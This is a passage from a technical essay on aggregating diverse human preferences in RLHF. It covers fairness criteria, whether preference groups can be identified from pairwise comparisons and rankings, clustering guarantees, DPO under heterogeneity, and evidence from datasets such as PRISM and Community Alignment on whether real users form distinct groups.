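The conflicts over proportionality remain under this restriction. Suppose 45 percent of parents want a strict answer, 45 percent want a permissive one, and 10 percent prefer the trial, which lies between them. The trial is the Condorcet winner because 55 percent prefer it to either alternative, but a policy that always gives the trial violates PPA. If the outer groups value the trial at 0.3, each of them also blocks that policy under the core. If they value it at 0.6, every policy that satisfies PPA is inefficient, because everyone would gain from moving equal amounts of probability from the two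 extremes to the trial.

Restricting which preferences people can hold helps more with honesty. Gibbard's theorem in favour of random dictatorships assumes that people can hold any preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in their model of two-way choices, nobody gains by lying under some other rules either, because a vote on one choice affects only that choice. They call these rules *voting by issues*. On each choice, a unanimous preference must win, and extra support for an action must never make it less likely. Majority voting and choosing a user at random both qualify. But a prompt with four possible answers doesn't fit this model, and dividing it into separate two-way choices could bring back the majority cycles.

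### Choosing a criterion for each context

Voting by issues lets developers use different rules for different questions. They could set emoji use and tone in proportion to users' preferences, and use majority rule for questions where inconsistent answers would cause trouble. Users still have no reason to lie, as long as the developers choose the rule for each question before seeing the votes.

For a prompt like the one about the social media account, the developer could base the choice on x, giving the trial when it is a good compromise and dividing the probability among the groups' favourites when it is not. Maximising Nash welfare already does roughly this. At x = 0.3 it gives every group's favourite at least 87 percent of the group's share, and from x = 0.47 it always gives the trial. The result is in the core each time, but the developer can no longer guarantee either PPA or Condorcet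 consistency for every prompt.

Choosing a rule by context also moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, because somebody has to decide which questions are matters of taste, which minimums to guarantee and how good a compromise must be. Groups that expect to lose under one rule will argue for another. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them. They add that ordinary RLHF already involves similar choices, since developers decide how much each person counts when they choose who labels the data.

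## How far apart must preference groups be to be learned?

Developers usually need to know the groups before they can apply a fairness criterion. Proportional rules depend on how large each group is, and the core and most welfare rules also depend on what each group wants. Users rarely say which group they belong to, so developers have to infer the groups from users' answers. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of data they collect and how much the groups differ.

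Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. If the groups are not identifiable from single comparisons, collecting more single comparisons will not help.

### One answer per user

Halpern and colleagues point out that one answer per user cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. If half of all users choose the first of two responses 90 percent of the time and the other half choose it 10 percent of the time, it is chosen 50 percent of the time on average, the same as if every user were indifferent.

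Asking each user the same comparison twice distinguishes the two populations. A user's two answers agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) when users hold strong opposite views, and 50 percent of the time when they are indifferent. With 50 users, the sampling error in this rate is about 7 percentage points, so even a small study can tell the populations apart.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. They code each answer as +1 or −1 and consider each user's average answer over many repetitions. The variance of these averages across users, τ, measures *persistent disagreement*. In an evenly split population, single anonymous answers are compatible with any τ from 0 to 1. Two answers from the same user determine it:

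τ = average of (first answer × second answer) − (average answer)².

In the example, τ is 0.64 for the opposed users and 0 for the indifferent ones. τ/2 is the rate at which two different users disagree minus the rate at which one user disagrees with themselves. For the opposed users, these rates are 50 and 18 percent.

Some users may also have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Repeated answers cannot distinguish these users from people who have a weak preference and answer inconsistently, but letting people abstain can. Saravanan and colleagues point out that developers can average out noise, adapt to persistent disagreement, and ask a better question when people have no preference. In their simulations, single answers were not enough to determine which remedy was appropriate, but repeated answers and abstentions together reliably were.

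The theorem assumes that a user's two answers are independent once the user's preference is fixed. But someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes a random answer look like a stable preference. Saravanan and colleagues also acknowledge that persistent disagreement doesn't always reflect different values, since some people may misread a question the same way every time.

### Two answers do not count the groups

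Persistent disagreement measures how widely preferences are spread, but not how many groups there are or how large they are. In a population where 32 percent of users always choose the first response, 32 percent always choose the second, and 36 percent pick at random, a user's two answers agree 82 percent of the time, the same as in the two-group population. A third answer doesn't help, because all three match 73 percent of the time in both populations. With four answers, all four match for 66 percent of users in the two-group population and 69 percent in the three-group one. Even with a thousand users, this difference is only about twice the sampling error.

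Developers can learn more from answers to different comparisons. In the example of the 13-year-old's social media account, suppose users answer without slips and the developers already know that only three rankings occur. Two comparisons are then enough to identify each user's group. Group A chooses the flat no (a) over b and then b over c, group B chooses b both times, and group C chooses a over b and then c over b. Developers need more answers from each user if they don't know which rankings occur, and more still if users occasionally slip.

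### Longer rankings

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary comparisons cannot identify users' underlying preferences if each user supplies a limited amount of data, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more responses can identify them, even if the rankings are incomplete. A ranking is more informative because it links several comparisons made by the same person.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give a less encouraging result, adapted from work by Zhao and colleagues in 2016. It concerns the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings built from the top by weighted draws, where a response's weight is exp(score). If there are k groups and each ranking contains m responses, the groups are not identifiable when

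m ≤ 2k − 1.

Developers therefore need rankings of at least four responses to recover two groups, and at least six to recover three. The example has three groups but only four responses, so if users' errors follow the Plackett-Luce model, even complete rankings do not guarantee that developers can recover the groups.

In an example from the paper, half of a population ranks four responses P, Q, R, S, and the other half ranks them Q, P, S, R. A population split evenly between P, Q, S, R and Q, P, R, S would produce the same rankings of any three responses. In both populations, half the users prefer P to Q and half prefer R to S. A ranking of three leaves out one of the four responses, so it cannot show whether the users who prefer P to Q also prefer R to S. Asking each user to compare P with Q and R with S, and recording both answers together, would show this without a longer ranking.

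Li and colleagues also trained a small language model on artificial rankings of two to eight responses from two to four groups. With pairwise comparisons and three or four groups, the model assigned rankings to groups no more accurately than chance. It recovered the groups when each ranking contained more than 2k responses.

These results appear to conflict with the theorem about rankings of three, because the MoPLEx limit implies that such rankings are not enough to identify even two groups. Both can hold only if Chidambaram and colleagues assume more about the data or use a weaker notion of identifiability. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict from generic identifiability. Strict identifiability requires that developers could recover every possible set of groups. Generic identifiability allows exceptions so rare that preferences drawn at random from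 a continuous range would almost never produce one. A single pair of indistinguishable populations therefore disproves strict identifiability but not generic identifiability.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) applies the generic notion to two groups that each follow a Bradley-Terry model. Counting equations shows why recovery might be possible even from single anonymous answers. With n responses, the data contain n(n − 1)/2 pairwise shares. There are 2n − 1 unknowns, made up of n − 1 score differences for each group and the groups' relative size. Four responses give too few shares, six for seven unknowns, but five responses give ten shares for nine unknowns.

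Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a solution in practice. Developers would have to detect the groups from small departures from a single Bradley-Terry model, so such a model would need to hold almost exactly within each group. Developers also can't learn anything about the groups from the data in one important case, when two equally large groups have exactly opposite scores. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, however strongly the groups feel.

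*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims more broadly that pooled comparisons cannot identify both the make-up of conflicting groups and their preferences, regardless of sample size. In its simulation, two groups had opposite preferences over five attributes, and a single reward model learned weights close to zero. The model's predicted choice probabilities were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population as a whole, but by about 25 points for each group.

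This shows that a model can fit well overall and still predict poorly for everyone. It does not establish the broader claim, because a model with two groups might have done better on the same data. Still, the position paper sensibly recommends that developers disclose which groups they assumed, how well the model fits each one, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on the assumed groups.

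Li and colleagues try to lengthen rankings without collecting more human judgments by generating extra responses with the untuned model and placing them below those that people have ranked. They prove that adding at least k responses makes the groups identifiable, provided that no group gives two added responses the same score. But the theorem concerns the probabilities of all rankings of the larger set, including rankings with a generated response at the top. The augmented data always places the original responses first, so those probabilities cannot be estimated from it. Li and colleagues report that their full method improved clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7 percent over simpler models, but tripling the length of the rankings contributed a gain of only 4.6 percent over training on the original ones.

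### How many repetitions does an average require?

Developers who only want to maximize the utilitarian sum don't need to identify the groups, because they can estimate each response's average utility directly. But single comparisons can still mislead them about which response has the higher average. Suppose 60 percent of users score y two points above z, and 40 percent score z four points above y. Under the Bradley-Terry model, y wins 54 percent of comparisons, although its average score is 0.4 points lower than z's.

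Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each user must repeat a comparison to prevent this. They study rankings of AI models, but the reasoning also applies to rankings of responses. If the average utilities of any two options differ by at least Δ, the required number of repetitions grows as log(1/Δ), and no method can achieve a slower growth rate. One simple method limits each user's estimated score difference to the possible range and averages the results, but the repetitions it needs grow as 1/Δ².

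The better methods write a score difference as an infinite series in the user's choice probability. With d repetitions, developers can estimate the first d terms without bias, and the remainder shrinks exponentially as d grows. Halving Δ therefore adds only a fixed number of answers per user, although the number of users must still grow roughly as 1/Δ².

Few datasets contain even this much repetition. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their method also assumes that one known parameter describes how consistently everyone chooses, so people who choose more consistently can appear to feel more strongly. Welfare rules based on Bradley-Terry scores have the same problem. Because the method estimates only averages, it doesn't provide the group shares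 that proportional rules need or the separate utilities that the core needs.

### Groups at least γ apart

Even when the groups are identifiable, developers have only a limited number of answers per user. Many guarantees therefore assume a minimum distance between groups. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, describe each user by a vector θ that contains weights for d known features of a response. Users in the same group have the same vector, and for any users u and v from different groups,

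distance between θ_u and θ_v ≥ γ.

Their algorithm estimates each user's vector from that user's own comparisons and calculates a margin of error. The margin depends on the direction in which the comparisons reveal least about the user's preferences, so a thousand comparisons that vary only in length still leave a wide margin. The algorithm connects two users if

distance between their estimates < γ̂ − α × (sum of their margins),

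where γ̂ is a threshold the developers choose and α is a safety factor of at least 1. To estimate what one user wants, it then pools that user's comparisons with those of everyone directly connected to them.

A small threshold makes even users with identical preferences harder to connect, because their margins have to fit inside it. Margins shrink with the square root of the amount of information, so halving the threshold roughly quadruples the data each user must supply. A threshold above γ, however, lets the algorithm connect users from different groups whose vectors are less than γ̂ apart.

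The error bound contains both effects. If the comparisons cover all the features, the loss for the user being served is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

√(d/λ) × (1/√N + γ̂ × √η).

N is the number of pooled comparisons, η is the fraction that comes from other groups, and λ measures how well the comparisons cover the features. The term with N is noise, which falls as the algorithm pools more data. The term with η is bias, and collecting more data with the same mixture of users does not reduce it. If γ̂ is no larger than γ, then with high probability the algorithm connects no users from different groups, and the bias disappears.

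Developers need a lower bound on γ to choose a safe threshold, but γ depends on the groups they are trying to find. If preferences vary gradually from person to person, γ is close to zero, and a threshold below γ would rule out almost all pooling. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues recommend a fairly small threshold in this case, which accepts some bias to reduce noise.

They tested the algorithm on artificial data and on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Its loss was 61 percent lower than that of k-means, a standard clustering method. They also let the algorithm ask the user more questions about the features that the existing data covered worst. This reduced the loss by 58 percent compared with asking random ones.

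The algorithm is designed to personalize answers and does not sort users into groups. It may connect user u to v and v to w without connecting u to w, so developers cannot determine group shares from the network. Users who have answered few questions have wide margins and often stay unconnected, so group sizes estimated from the connections would mostly reflect users who answer many questions.

### Clustering without a minimum distance

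Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, do not assume a minimum distance. As in MaxMin-RLHF, developers choose the number of groups, K, and the algorithm assigns each user to the best-fitting reward model. If users differ in how they weigh k shared traits and each supplies n comparisons, the bound on the average loss per user has roughly the form

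[k × K × log(n/k) / n + (average discrepancy)²]^(1/4),

leaving out constants and smaller terms. The discrepancy compares a user's data with those of the group to which the algorithm assigned them. It is the largest difference, over all possible reward functions, in how well one function predicts the two sets of comparisons. Raising K lowers the discrepancy but leaves less data for each reward model.

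Halving the noise in this guarantee takes about sixteen times as many comparisons per user because of the fourth root. In Park and colleagues' guarantee for learning a separate reward function for each user, halving it takes only about four times as many. They attribute the slower rate mainly to having to cover every possible assignment of users to groups.

Their guarantee also requires *diversity*, meaning that users' preferences must vary substantially along all k traits. If only a small minority, well below 1/k of users, cares about a trait, the users as a whole will generally fail this condition. The bound also applies to the total loss over all users, so a small group could be badly served while the total remains low.

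*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that a group's estimated scores stay close to the true ones even when a few users are wrongly assigned to it. These errors affect estimates of group shares more, especially for small groups.

### Misplaced users and distorted shares

Suppose developers sort users into two groups by the majority of each user's answers to comparisons on which the groups differ. Members of one group choose the option that group favors with probability 0.7, and members of the other choose it with probability 0.3. With five answers per user, developers misplace 16 percent of users, and with fifteen they misplace 5 percent. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, they still misplace 35 percent with fifteen answers and need about 270 to reduce this to 5 percent.

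A group with share s then appears to have the share

s × (1 − e) + (1 − s) × e,

where e is the fraction of users misplaced. The table shows what happens to a minority of 20 percent.

| Answer probabilities | Misplaced after 5 answers | Apparent minority | Misplaced after 15 answers | Apparent minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1% | 21% | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 16% | 30% | 5% | 23% |
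| 0.55 and 0.45 | 41% | 44% | 35% | 41% |

The minority looks larger than it is because the majority has four times as many users who can be put in the wrong group. A random dictatorship based on these group labels would give the minority's favourite answer 30 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

The minority may not benefit, because the labels also distort what developers learn about its preferences. In the 30 percent case, only 56 percent of the users labelled as minority belong to it. On a new comparison with the same answer probabilities, the labelled group chooses the minority's side 52 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the real minority. A reward model trained on the labelled group would therefore score the two answers almost equally.

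A more accurate method of assignment can instead understate the minority's share. If developers know that the minority makes up only 20 percent of users, they make the fewest mistakes by requiring stronger evidence before assigning anyone to it. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, that means at least four minority answers out of five. This rule misplaces 12 percent of users instead of 16 percent, but it assigns only 13 percent to the minority.

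For proportional rules, developers should therefore avoid counting labels. If they know the error rate of the majority method, they can correct the share with

s = (apparent share − e) / (1 − 2e).

The correction turns an apparent share of 30 percent back into 20 percent. But assuming an error rate of 20 percent when it is really 16 gives a corrected share of 16 percent. When the error rate is 35 percent, the correction more than triples any error in the apparent share.

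Methods based on expectation-maximization can avoid hard labels. MoPLEx estimates a group's share by averaging, over all rankings, the probability that each ranking came from that group. A ranking that fits two groups equally well then counts partly towards each. This works if the groups are identifiable and the model of how people choose is right.

With more groups, the distortion depends on which groups are mistaken for each other. In the three-group example, suppose 16 percent of users are misplaced and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other two groups. Group A's share falls from 45 to 42 percent and group C's rises from 20 to 23 percent. The distortion would be larger if all the mistakes were between A and C. Kim and colleagues' proportional algorithm uses only pooled comparisons, so it doesn't need to assign users to groups, but it guarantees each group only part of its share.

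### Visible difference and conflict

Developers can find preference groups more easily when the groups are further apart, but a compromise between them is then often worse. Suppose answers lie on a scale from strict (0) to permissive (1), and each group values an answer at 1 minus its distance from the group's ideal. If the two ideals are 0.4 and 0.6, the midpoint has a value of 0.9 to both groups. If the ideals are 0 and 1, its value is only 0.5.

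Suppose also that Bradley-Terry scores are four times these utilities. When offered the two ideals, members of the closer groups choose their own 69 percent of the time, so sorting users by five answers puts about 18 percent in the wrong group. Members of the distant groups choose their own ideal 98 percent of the time, so sorting them by a single answer misplaces only about 2 percent. Group guarantees are therefore easiest to apply to distant groups, which may also have the least to gain from a shared compromise.

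How visibly groups differ is nevertheless separate from how much they conflict over outcomes. In the social media account example, the distance between any two groups' lists of utilities is about 1.35, whatever the value of x. This is because all the groups assign the trial (d) the same utility, x, which cancels out when one list is subtracted from another. Developers could therefore identify the groups perfectly without learning whether the trial is a good compromise.

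Groups can also differ clearly without conflicting. In Chakraborty and colleagues' film review experiment, a short, positive review could satisfy both groups. A clustering method would find two well-separated groups, but developers would have no reason to divide the answers between them.

Groups that disagree on only a few prompts are more worrying. Suppose two groups agree on 95 percent of prompts and want opposite answers on the other 5 percent. Their preferences look almost identical on average, so a clustering method could easily merge them. If each user judges fifteen randomly chosen prompts, 46 percent of users never see one that the groups disagree on. To find such groups, developers have to collect comparisons on prompts where they expect users to disagree.

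Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, makes a related distinction for systems that adapt to each user. Kang assumes that users weigh shared traits differently and finds that a system can learn these traits efficiently only if users' preferences cover all the directions that could change which response is best. If they do, a simple learning method's total loss stays bounded however long the system runs. Otherwise, the loss of every method in a broad class grows at least logarithmically.

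Differences that never change the best response therefore do not matter for this purpose. But Kang's condition concerns each user's best response separately. Two groups with different favourites might be nearly as happy with the same second choice, so developers would still have to measure x before deciding how to treat them.

### Training directly on disagreements

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask whether methods that need no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), can find the policy that maximizes average reward across user types, minus the usual KL penalty. They choose this target because, unlike maximin or Nash welfare, it is the same for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Like Aiyer and Shao, they take the consistency of users' choices as a measure of how strongly users feel.

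Ordinary DPO does not reach this target, even with unlimited data. Like ordinary reward training, it follows the Borda rule, so its result depends on which comparisons developers collect. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. In 306 of them, changing how often the alternatives appeared could change the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could change the top option.

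There is a proof that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons alone, but two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction to DPO. DPO treats the average choice probability as if it were the probability at the average reward difference. The correction adds a term for how much reward differences vary between users, which developers can estimate from pairs of labels, much as they can estimate persistent disagreement. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected method favoured the ones with the highest average reward.

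Shirali and colleagues then consider much richer data, with one label from every type for each comparison. A *consistent* method is one that reaches the best policy as the data grow without limit. They find a consistent loss function by using only the comparisons on which all types agree. Let Δ_u be how much more reward type u gets from y than from z. Under Bradley-Terry,

P(all choose y) / P(all choose z) = exp(sum of Δ_u over all types).

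Unanimous labels therefore depend on the total reward, and a policy can learn from them through a slightly modified DPO loss that ignores every comparison on which the types disagree.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss must ignore these comparisons if it depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign. Developers who train a policy directly therefore have to choose between a method that reaches the right answer given enough data and one that uses all the data.

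The more the types conflict, the more data the consistent loss discards. Suppose there are four equally large types, two of which choose y with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.3. Only 9 percent of comparisons are unanimous. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, fewer than 2 percent are. If the three groups in the social media example always answered according to their rankings, no comparison would be unanimous, so the loss would discard all the data.

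Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations, with three artificial user types that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward in 67.4 percent of test cases, and the consistent loss did so in 71.7 percent. But to create the data for the consistent loss, they drew new labels for each comparison until all three types agreed. In a real study, each additional round would require more human judgments, so this test does not show how much human labeling the method would need.

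They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons before running DPO. This method is consistent and uses all the data, but developers must train and store several reward models and either know each user's type or infer it accurately. Even then, the resulting policy maximizes average reward, so it can still ignore a small group.

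## Do real users fall into separate preference groups?

Researchers have so far found little sign that real users fall into a few distinct groups whose members want the same things across many prompts. Users do disagree a great deal, and some questions divide them sharply. A clustering method set to find three groups will return three even if preferences vary smoothly from one person to the next, so developers who apply fairness criteria to learned groups need separate evidence that the groups exist.

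### Two large datasets

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. They grouped participants by traits such as region rather than by their preferences. Model rankings differed between groups. For example, one model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall. But rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, so chance may explain part of these differences. Even people who asked nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?", liked different responses.

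In the US sample, people chose the most popular model first only 45 percent of the time when they saw it next to three others. So no model was the first choice a majority of the time, which can happen with or without distinct preference groups. When participants rated how important it was for a model to reflect their values, their answers roughly formed a bell curve around the middle of the scale, with no sign of two separate groups.

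*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. For most prompts, two of the responses expressed opposing values, either traditional and secular or security and self-expression. A third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. Zhang and colleagues scored the opposing responses 0 and 1 and the balanced response 0.5, then averaged each person's scores, leaving out the default answers. In every country, the averages varied widely but had a single peak near 0.5, the balanced score.

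The survey rules out two camps that always chose opposite poles, since they would have produced two peaks, but it doesn't rule out milder divisions. If the two dimensions were equally common, each average rests on about seven choices, and someone who picked at random would often average 0.15 or more away from the centre. With that much noise, two camps with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6 would blend into one peak. The noise also makes people look more varied than they are.

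Ordinary preference datasets can also hide groups because people can't choose a response they aren't offered. Zhang and colleagues found that when models generated four responses in the usual way, the set contained a traditional response only 15 percent of the time. When they told a model to write responses with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators.

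### Differences between and within demographic groups

Demographic groups are easy to define, but they seem to account for only a small part of how people differ. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI for emotional support, country of residence accounted for 4 to 6 percent of the variance on three measures. This small share doesn't imply the study's conclusion that demographics account for most of the variation, because the remainder includes differences between people with the same demographics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles. Neither figure measures how people choose between chatbot responses.

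Two groups can have opposite majorities even when group membership explains little of the variance in their answers. Suppose two equally large groups answer a yes-or-no question, and 61 percent of one group and 39 percent of the other choose yes. Group membership then explains only about 5 percent of the variance. A policy that gave each group its majority's answer would give 39 percent of each group the answer they didn't choose.

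Larger gaps do occur. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of young Malaysians about preferential treatment for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous peoples. Seventy-three percent of Malay respondents wanted to keep the preferential treatment, while 65 percent of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. Still, more than a quarter of each group did not share its majority's view.

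These differences can affect who benefits from a model. In simulations with the US sample, Kirk and colleagues had groups of 100 participants choose the model for everyone. Models chosen by white participants seemed to suit the whole sample better than those chosen by a representative group, but they suited non-white participants less well.

Developers could try to capture more variation by combining traits such as age, gender and religion. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that finer groups bring more sampling error and encourage unsupported assumptions about their members. In a sample of 300 people split into twelve equal groups, a 50 percent result for any one group would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

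### Can a model learn what each person wants?

If people belong to distinct preference groups, some of a person's choices should help predict the rest. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using a model that adds an adjustment for each user to a shared reward. For 200 Community Alignment annotators, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the adjustments changed accuracy on new comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points, leaving it at about 67 percent. The adjustments also brought no reliable benefit for 1,029 PRISM participants, though these participants had supplied far fewer comparisons.

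The method can detect opposed groups when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences for two such groups in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. But they acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker or take a form their model cannot represent. The adjustments can only reweight features from one existing reward model, so they would miss anything those features leave out.

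They also found that a formatting error had inflated earlier results for LoRe, another method that learns individual rewards. Its published code formatted rejected responses differently from preferred ones, so a model could identify the preferred response from the formatting alone. After they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

An experiment with real users found a small benefit from personalization. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. One had been fine-tuned on everybody's pooled preferences, and another had also learned from each participant's own earlier ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original model and the personalized one 5.8 points above it. The pooled model therefore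 achieved about three quarters of the personalized model's improvement without using any information about the individual.

These results count against large differences between users that persist across all kinds of prompts. They are weaker evidence about a single divisive question, because people who disagree about social media accounts may agree about most other things and may divide differently on the next question.

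### Disagreement without camps

Annotators can disagree for reasons other than minority values, though studies often treat disagreement as evidence of such values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analysed HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In 43 percent of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

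Carelessness doesn't easily explain this pattern, because annotators who chose different labels marked much the same words as justification as those who agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that people apply different thresholds for hatred. This is plausible, but thresholds could just as easily vary gradually across annotators as divide them into a strict group and a lenient one. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the same people are consistently strict across posts and how their thresholds are distributed. The study didn't sort annotators into groups, and Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three labels per post, without demographic data, aren't enough even to distinguish different thresholds from noise.

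They also trained a classifier with a separate component for each of 106 annotators, and it did worse on disputed posts than a classifier trained on majority labels. This result is weak evidence against individual differences, because they averaged the components' predictions into a single answer before scoring it.

People who prefer different answers may also find the same answers acceptable. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79 percent of prompts, two or more of the responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people, though not necessarily to the same two. But participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting that many at random would have produced a figure of about 80 percent. The more useful finding is that people accepted about two of the three responses on average, so forcing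 them to choose one would have made many of them look more opposed than they were.

### Do recorded choices express preferences?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that some annotators may have no preference to record. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of these cases. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

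Inconsistent annotators can look like a preference group. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a systematic bias towards permissive judgments. A simpler explanation could be random answering, which moves a person's average towards the middle of the scale and so lowers it if most prompts deserve high ratings. Either way, an algorithm that clusters annotators by their ratings could wrongly group inconsistent annotators as a permissive minority. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6 percent of prompts.

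The best reply is that these choices are noisy but still carry some information about preferences. When PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked the four models, the two methods gave the same favourite 69 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Their general wishes for how an AI should behave also seemed stable. After two years, 92 percent agreed that their earlier description of those wishes still reflected their preferences, although Kirk and colleagues showed them the old text, which may have encouraged agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use.

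Noise in users' answers weakens claims about groups more than claims about shared preferences. Errors largely cancel when developers average over thousands of users, but an estimate for one person or a small group relies on far fewer answers. Unstable answers may therefore help explain why Eldagla and colleagues could learn a shared reward but gained nothing from adjusting it for individuals.

### Groups that exist by construction

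Much of the evidence for group methods comes from experiments in which the researchers created the groups. For example, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) uses 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. Twenty raters prefer short answers, twenty prefer long ones, and twenty prefer technical answers of medium length. Each rater follows their group's preference 80 or 85 percent of the time.

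Clustering recovered these groups only partly, with an *adjusted Rand index* of 0.443. The ordinary Rand index (RI) is the fraction of all pairs of raters who are together in both groupings or apart in both. The adjusted version corrects for agreement by chance:

adjusted index = (RI − RI expected by chance) / (1 − RI expected by chance).

The adjusted Rand index equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. If each cluster contained 16 raters from one group and two from each of the others, the index would be 0.47. A score of 0.443 therefore means that roughly a fifth of raters are in the wrong cluster, assuming the mistakes are spread evenly.

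This happened even though the groups' preferred lengths did not overlap. Average length alone would probably have separated most raters, but Gopinadh and colleagues described each rater by 385 numbers, only one of which was length. Whether clustering finds a group depends on both how much users differ and how developers describe them.

Training a separate reward model for each cluster raised accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Gopinadh and colleagues say the original gap arose because the majority dominated, but all three groups were the same size. The single reward model was also a weak baseline, because its 46.9 percent accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

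Simulations like this favor methods that assume separate groups, because each simulated rater is designed to belong to exactly one group and to differ from its other members only by random error. Eldagla and colleagues found that a reward learned for each user predicted 91 percent of choices by 60 artificial users, while a shared reward predicted only 52 percent. This advantage disappeared with real people. MaxMin-RLHF sorted every user correctly, but GPT-4 played those users, so the result may not hold for real people.

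Simulated users are a poor guide to how separate real groups are. Language models that play users can exaggerate group differences even when nobody intends it. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained 60 to 69 percent of simulated people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with 10 percent among real people. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that simulated members of a demographic group give much more uniform answers than real members do. Models can also understate group differences. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), they reproduced only about half of the real variation between societies.

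### Choosing the number of groups

If preferences vary continuously, there is no correct number of groups, and the developer has to pick one. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) illustrates this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Each additional group improves the model's fit, so the paper uses a rule of thumb and stops at four, after which the improvement becomes small. This is a reasonable way to summarize the data, but it doesn't show that people fall into four distinct groups.

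The choice can change the policy. Return to the question about the 13-year-old's social media account, and let the trial (d) be worth x = 0.4 to everyone. With three groups, the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, always gives the trial. Now suppose the developer merges groups B and C and defines the merged group's utility as the average over its members:

merged utility = (0.35 × utility of B + 0.20 × utility of C) / 0.55.

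The merged group values the flat no (a) at 0.04, the yes (b) at 0.64, the list of questions (c) at 0.43 and the trial (d) at 0.4. If the policy gives a with probability p and b otherwise, group A gets 0.1 + 0.9p and the merged group gets 0.636 − 0.6p. Both get 0.42 at p = 0.36, so this lottery beats the trial. No policy can give both groups more than 0.42, because with weights of 0.4 on group A's utility and 0.6 on the merged group's, the weighted average is 0.42 for a and b, 0.40 for d and 0.26 for c.

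The table shows the maximin policy for every way of grouping the same parents, with the utilities of the original groups.

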